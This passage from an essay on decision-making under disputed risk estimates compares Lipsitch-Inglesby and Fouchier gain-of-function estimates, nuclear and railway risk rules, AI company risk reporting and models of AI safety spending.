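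Feynman also found that the standards for approving a launch had gradually slipped. The rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, though they weren't designed to. Since those shuttles had come back safely, officials concluded that the same damage was acceptable on the next flight. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. Each flight was judged against the one before it, much as each AI model is in the example with two companies.

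The managers' figure is a less certain case of Goodhart's law. Feynman offered two explanations for it. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, which would fit the law well. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they didn't know what their engineers thought, which would mean an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anybody intending to deceive.

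A limit on total risk gives an AI company a reason to underestimate the danger of its own model, and a limit on added risk also gives it a reason to overestimate the danger of other companies' models. Suppose the annual risk of some attack is 0.40% with existing models and would be 0.50% with a new one. If the company overestimates the existing risk by a fifth, at 0.48%, its estimate of the added risk falls by four fifths, from 0.10 percentage points to 0.02.

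Going back to absolute limits wouldn't remove the temptation. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic abandoned its old thresholds on models' abilities partly because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

It can help to show the estimate to people who don't need it to be low. Anthropic collects staff criticism of each risk report and sends it to the chief executive with the report, so an engineer's higher figure should at least reach the person who decides. The company must show the complete final report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, everyone in the larger group was entitled to the complete version. Outsiders have also begun to check the work. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods behind a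 risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

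## Deciding when the baseline is disputed

Regulators and funders usually have to act before anyone has settled how large a risk is. The most extreme case is research that makes flu viruses more transmissible. In 2014 and 2015, scientists published two estimates of the chance that one laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic in a given year, and one was about 40 million times the other.

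### Two estimates for the same kind of laboratory

The research adapts bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Its supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might spread among humans. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for such work on flu and on two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and gave an illustrative calculation of the risk.

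They started with US records of accidents involving dangerous pathogens, which showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60% chance that such an infection would spread out of control. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year, the range Scientific American reported.

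Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They give 2 million deaths as the low estimate for a pandemic, but their inputs give about 17 million, which fits the expected toll of 2,000 much better.) They listed reasons why their numbers might be too high or too low, and invited others to challenge them.

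Ron Fouchier, who runs one of the laboratories in question, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the infections in the US records involved a virus, and therefore put the rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's other safeguards, by about three for vaccination and by five for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people working in the facility, his estimate comes to less than one infection every million years.

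Fouchier also lowered the estimated chance that an infection would spread. He divided the range of 5 to 60% by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the viruses probably spread less easily than pandemic flu. He concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak far less often than once every 33 billion years.

| Estimate for one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
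|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a year | 0.2% | 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60% | 2.5 to 30 in a million | 20,000 |
| Chance of starting a pandemic in a year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

The two sides disagree at both steps, but more about what happens after an infection than about how often infections occur.

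Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, accepted that good safeguards justify some reduction in the estimated infection rate but called Fouchier's factor of ten arbitrary. They also noted that a record of no infections is compatible with any rate up to about three divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15% a year, not far below their original 0.2%. Many of the workers in the data used for the 0.2% figure had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the figure for those protections counts them twice.

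They thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, believing it was harmless. The original laboratory's safeguards can't protect people in the laboratory that receives such material.

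This last objection weakens Fouchier's estimate the most. Suppose one infection in 20 goes unnoticed and then spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. The chance of spread is then at least 0.25 to 3%, a thousand times Fouchier's figure, even if his safeguards work perfectly in the other 19 cases. Multiplying several large reductions together gives a tiny number only if no single mistake can defeat them all.

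Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues' argument about model error. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's calculation is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in a million. That is one hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate but more than 30,000 times Fouchier's highest.

The first of Fouchier's two further arguments was that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is true even on his critics' figures, since the natural risk is about 3% a year and the laboratory risk is at most 0.1%. But it only shows that the laboratory's relative effect is small. The laboratory would add the same number of expected deaths even if natural pandemics were much rarer.

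He also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also make the research less useful. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the results to identify dangerous natural viruses would be wrong three times out of four.

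### Expected value and the break-even point

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To calculate this for the flu research, a regulator needs to estimate the benefits as well as the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the research should be compared with what the same money could achieve in other flu research or public health work, not with doing nothing. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) go further in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They use the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics, to argue that experiments that endanger lives are acceptable only if safer methods can't provide the same benefits.

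Suppose that one laboratory's research would save 100 more lives a year than the best safer alternative, and that an escaped virus would kill 17 million people. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk, the laboratory causes an expected 1,700 deaths a year, so the regulator should forbid the work. On Fouchier's estimate, it causes far less than one expected death a year, so she should allow it.

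The work breaks even when the chance of a pandemic is 100 divided by 17 million, or 1 in 170,000 per year. The regulator therefore only has to decide whether the risk is above or below that figure, not whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 33 billion. If she thinks one of those two estimates must be right, she should allow the work only if she is more than 94% confident in Fouchier's estimate of 1 in 33 billion. If the virus could kill 1.4 billion people, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 14 million.

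For research that lowers an existing risk, one can calculate a break-even baseline, the baseline risk at which the expected benefit equals the cost. Let *p* be the baseline, *f* the fraction by which the research cuts it, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the research. The research lowers the probability of catastrophe by *fp*, so its expected benefit is *fpL*. Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *p* gives the break-even baseline:

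*p*\* = *C*/(*fL*)

Consider a $100 million programme that cuts the risk of human extinction by 1% of its level. If we value the loss at $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each person alive, *p*\* is $100 million divided by $80 trillion, which is 1 in 800,000. The programme is worth its cost if the baseline is higher than that. A more expensive measure needs a higher baseline, as these invented examples show:

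| Measure | Cost | Cut in the risk | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 800,000 |
| Large international programme | $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 800 |
| Worldwide delay of a technology | $40 trillion | 10% | 1 in 20 |

In the 2023 project on AI risk, the median skeptic's final estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's was 20%. If we treat that catastrophe as equivalent to extinction, both groups should support the $100 million programme, because even the skeptics' estimate is about a thousand times the programme's break-even baseline. The skeptics would be almost indifferent to the international programme, and the two groups would disagree about the delay.

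The formula relies on premise (2), that the research cuts the risk by the same fraction whatever the baseline is. A hundredfold error in *f* affects the answer as much as the same error in *p*. If the programme cuts the risk by only 0.01%, its break-even baseline rises to 1 in 8,000. People who argue for months about the baseline often accept a guess about *f* without comment.

Breaking even also means only that the programme is better than wasting the money. At $4,000 per life saved, $100 million spent on malaria nets would save 25,000 people. For the programme to save as many in expectation, the baseline must be at least 1 in 3,200. The skeptics' estimate is still high enough, but an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which easily passes the break-even test, would not be.

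### Minimising the worst regret

Expected value requires the regulator to say how likely each estimate is to be right. Minimax regret doesn't. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the figures above, in lives per laboratory-year:

| Choice | Regret if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Regret if the risk is 1 in 33 billion | Largest regret |
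|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Forbid the research | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the regulator allows the research and the higher estimate is right, the research causes 1,700 expected deaths and saves 100 lives, an avoidable net loss of 1,600. If she forbids it and Fouchier is right, she loses only the 100 lives it would have saved. Under minimax regret, she should therefore forbid it.

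If she can permit part of the work, then under the rule she should allow about 6% of it. Her largest regret would be about 94 lives under either estimate, slightly less than with a complete ban. Maximizing expected value would usually mean permitting all of the work or none of it, because every laboratory has the same harms and benefits.

The rule's weakness is that it counts every possibility on the list equally, however unlikely. Suppose a supporter of the research says that it might lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives per laboratory-year, at no risk. Adding that possibility makes the largest regret of a ban 5,000 lives per laboratory-year, and the rule now recommends allowing all or most of the work. The supporter only had to persuade the regulator to list the vaccine, not show that it was likely. Minimax regret is useful when people agree about which outcomes are realistic but not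 about their probabilities. If they also disagree about which outcomes are realistic, they will argue about what to list instead of about probabilities.

### Fixed limits

A regulator can instead set a limit in advance and refuse any research that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in a million chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is at least 100 times higher than that, while Fouchier's is more than 30,000 times lower. The limit doesn't settle which estimate to use, so it has to come with a rule about who makes the estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the result to direct the assessment.

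For AI, Raman and colleagues recommend limits with a margin of safety large enough to cover errors in the estimates. If an estimate could be too low by a factor of 100, for example, a developer should have to show that the estimated risk is 100 times lower than society would tolerate. This works for ordinary uncertainty, but a margin large enough to cover a disagreement by a factor of 40 million would rule out nearly everything.

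The US government now avoids the problem for some pathogen research by banning federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes research whose potential benefits don't outweigh its risks and which nobody should carry out "in any circumstance". The ban covers seven kinds of work, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), including making pathogens more transmissible and reviving extinct ones such as the 1918 flu virus. The policy also bars funding for mirror life. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's.

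Even this ban requires someone to estimate risks. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, it covers research that could significantly harm society and that aims at a listed outcome, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, which means someone must judge what counts as substantial. Borderline projects can still receive funding after an independent body reviews their risks and benefits, so the policy combines a fixed limit for the clearest cases with something like an expected-value test for the rest. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

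Agencies had up to 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as its expected effective date. The policy doesn't stop privately funded work. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the government thinks a full ban would need new legislation, and that officials are studying the options.

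Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease work altogether. Huxiu also reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. With a fixed limit, the government doesn't have to argue about each experiment's probability of disaster, but the limit also restricts any research that fits the definition and poses little danger.

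### Two limits on added risk

Nuclear regulators in the United States use a limit that depends on the baseline. Regulatory Guide 1.174, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies when the owner of a power plant wants to change something that the plant's licence covers. One of its tests concerns the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

| Increase in the yearly risk of core damage | What the regulator normally does |
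|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Refuses to consider it |

Suppose the operators of two plants each propose a change that would add 5 in a million to their plant's risk. One plant's total risk is 20 in a million and the other's is 200 in a million. The change would raise the safer plant's risk by a quarter and the other plant's by only a fortieth, but the regulator will consider it only for the safer plant. A rule that limited the relative increase would instead allow the largest absolute increases at the most dangerous plants.

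Under the guide, regulators should also consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes, since small increases in risk can add up. A change must also preserve safety margins and several layers of protection, even if it passes the numerical test. But the test requires the kind of failure model that engineers have for reactors and lack for AI systems and engineered viruses.

GAMAB, the European transport principle that the GovAI brief mentioned, avoids absolute numbers. It stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good". A new railway system, for instance, must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, though it can be worse in one respect if it makes up for that in another. Engineers who disagree about the absolute risk of a fatal accident can often agree that the new signals will fail less often than the old ones.

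GAMAB makes most sense when the new system replaces the old one. Replacing a train line with an equally safe one leaves the total risk unchanged. But adding a second, equally safe flu laboratory roughly doubles the risk, and a new AI model is usually used alongside existing ones, at least for a while. The principle also can't be applied when nothing comparable exists, as with mirror bacteria, and under it any level of risk that people have tolerated so far counts as acceptable.

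### Finding out more first

Lipsitch and Inglesby recommended a pause until somebody had assessed the risk properly. To calculate what such an assessment might be worth, suppose the regulator gives 10% credence to the estimate of 1 in 10,000 and 90% to Fouchier's. Allowing the research would then cause an average net loss of 70 lives per laboratory-year, so she forbids it. If she could learn which estimate is right, she would allow the research if it were Fouchier's, saving 100 lives per laboratory-year. Since she gives that a 90% chance, the information would save an average of 90 lives for every laboratory-year of future work.

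If she gives the higher estimate only 1% credence, she will allow the research without further study, and the information is worth 16 lives per laboratory-year. At 0.01% credence, it is worth about a sixth of a life. Information is valuable when it could change the decision, so its value is highest near the break-even point and falls as the person deciding becomes more certain.

Flu researchers have paused work before to allow for debate. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes a voluntary pause that 39 of them announced in January 2012, which they planned for 60 days but which lasted about a year. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the funding pause of 2014 lasted until December 2017, when officials lifted it after adopting a new system of oversight. The pauses gave people time to write rules, but they were still arguing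 over the same experiments when the government banned funding for them in 2026.

Better accident records would help with part of the dispute. If the chance of an infection is 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 laboratory-years is about 5%. So a record of that length with no infections, from the right kind of laboratory, would be good evidence against the 0.2% figure. But showing with similar confidence that the rate is below Fouchier's 1 in a million would take three million infection-free laboratory-years.

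The regulator can decide with less data, since she only needs to know whether the risk is below 1 in 170,000. If an infection has a 5% chance of spreading, she needs to know that infections happen less than once in 8,500 laboratory-years. Showing this would take about 25,000 laboratory-years without an infection, or nearly 90 years at the roughly 290 laboratories a year covered by the US records. Studying near misses would be faster, because accidental exposures are much more common than infections. It would also show how often staff fail to notice an exposure at once, which is the weakest part of Fouchier's estimate.

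The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has proposed collecting more of this information. A draft policy from August 2026 would require NIH-supported institutions to report confirmed or possible laboratory infections, escapes that could endanger the public, and any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, including possible exposures (NIH, 2026). The rules would cover dangerous microbes in general, not only research with engineered genetic material. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for something similar in 2015, when they complained that the published records didn't separate laboratories by security level.

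### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile if AI poses at least as large a risk. His models suggest that spending at least 1% of output each year can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations.

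When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. That figure reflects what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying, not the worth of a particular person's life. One percent of US output is about $850 per person per year. Dividing $850 by $10 million gives 0.0085%, so by this rough calculation, spending that much breaks even if it lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 12,000.

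If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade, or about 0.1% a year, the spending has to remove 8.5% of the risk to break even. If the chance is 0.1% over the decade, it has to remove 85%, and if the chance is much lower than that, it can't break even. Jones's conclusion therefore depends on a baseline that many forecasters reject, and on money buying a substantial reduction in risk. A few billion dollars might pay for all the useful research that today's scientists can do, in which case the next hundred billion would achieve little. The comparison with COVID-19 is also loose, because much of the output lost in the pandemic wasn't deliberately given up for safety.

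Computing power, like money, has to be divided. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that splits its computing power among making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. A regulator in the model wants to minimise the chance that humans lose control of AI, but must limit how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from serving customers or from capabilities research.

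The answer depends mostly on what happens when the company finishes developing its most advanced system. If customers can immediately use the computing power this frees, delay harms them a lot, and they should give up some services now. If they can't, delay does them little harm, and capability research should contribute too. In the main version of the model, the dividing line is whether customers would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power afterwards.

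This line stays in the same place when the baseline chance of catastrophe changes from 75% to 25%. Taking computing power from customers, and spending more of it on safety early, lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in the other. These reductions differ in both percentage points and relative terms, but safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces the danger at each moment by a proportion. If we convert the probabilities into the total danger that humanity passes through, the cut is about 48% in both cases. The line probably doesn't move because making the danger nearly five times as large at every moment doesn't change which source of computing power removes more of it for a given cost.

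Gan applies minimax regret to a different uncertainty, how well safety research works. The regulator may have to set fixed shares of computing power before anyone knows this. Among the possibilities he tests, choosing the shares that minimise the largest regret does nearly as well as choosing them with that knowledge, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. In that case a company that works on safety also speeds up, so the same shares lead to different losses, and learning how strong this effect is becomes much more valuable.

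These results describe one company under one regulator, with a rival represented only by a deadline. Gan assumes that the danger ends once the most advanced system is complete, and the main figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which development takes 18 months. Gan presents the probabilities as conditional on that scenario, not as forecasts. The limit on customers' losses is also an input, set at 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during development. A regulator who believed the baseline was 1 in a million would have no reason to take that much from them. So although the model shows that the baseline may not matter for how to divide a safety budget, it doesn't show the same for how large the budget should be.

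### Whether a precise baseline matters

This distinction helps with the dispute over whether the exact baseline matters. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* challenges readers to name a project that they would fund if the risk from AI were 1 to 10% but not if it were 90 to 99%, or the other way round. The challenge is hard to meet with most research projects. The $100 million programme is worth its cost at any baseline above 1 in 800,000, so its funder doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 2% or 60%.

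But the commenter who works on prioritisation was thinking about larger decisions, including some where the baseline determines whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a government could delay a powerful AI system by a year for safety tests. The tests would cut the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a fifth, but the delay would add one percentage point to the chance that a hostile rival gets there first, with equally bad results. The delay reduces the total risk only if the baseline risk of an accident is above 5%. The concerned experts, who put it at 20%, should therefore favor the delay, while the skeptics, who put it at 0.12%, should oppose it.

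The post's author replied that any risk above 1% would be enough to settle such questions, because a sensible society would be very cautious at 1%. That is wrong in this example for baselines between 1% and 5%, where caution about accidents increases the total risk. The author was right, though, that the difference between 10% and 90% wouldn't change the decision. Another commenter suggested that only the order of magnitude matters, and that people don't agree even on that. The author accepted this as a better way to put the claim.

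The same commenter's claim that credible figures would be worth billions of dollars is true for some decisions but not others. A funder who thinks the baseline is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20% should pay nothing to learn which is right before funding the $100 million programme, because she would fund it either way. But the worldwide delay in the earlier table, which costs $40 trillion, has a net benefit of $120 trillion if the baseline is 20% and a net loss of about $39 trillion if it is 0.12%. Without more information she should choose the delay, with a 50% chance of making that loss. Learning the true baseline first would therefore be worth about $19.5 trillion to her, and she would only need to know reliably whether it is above or below 5%.
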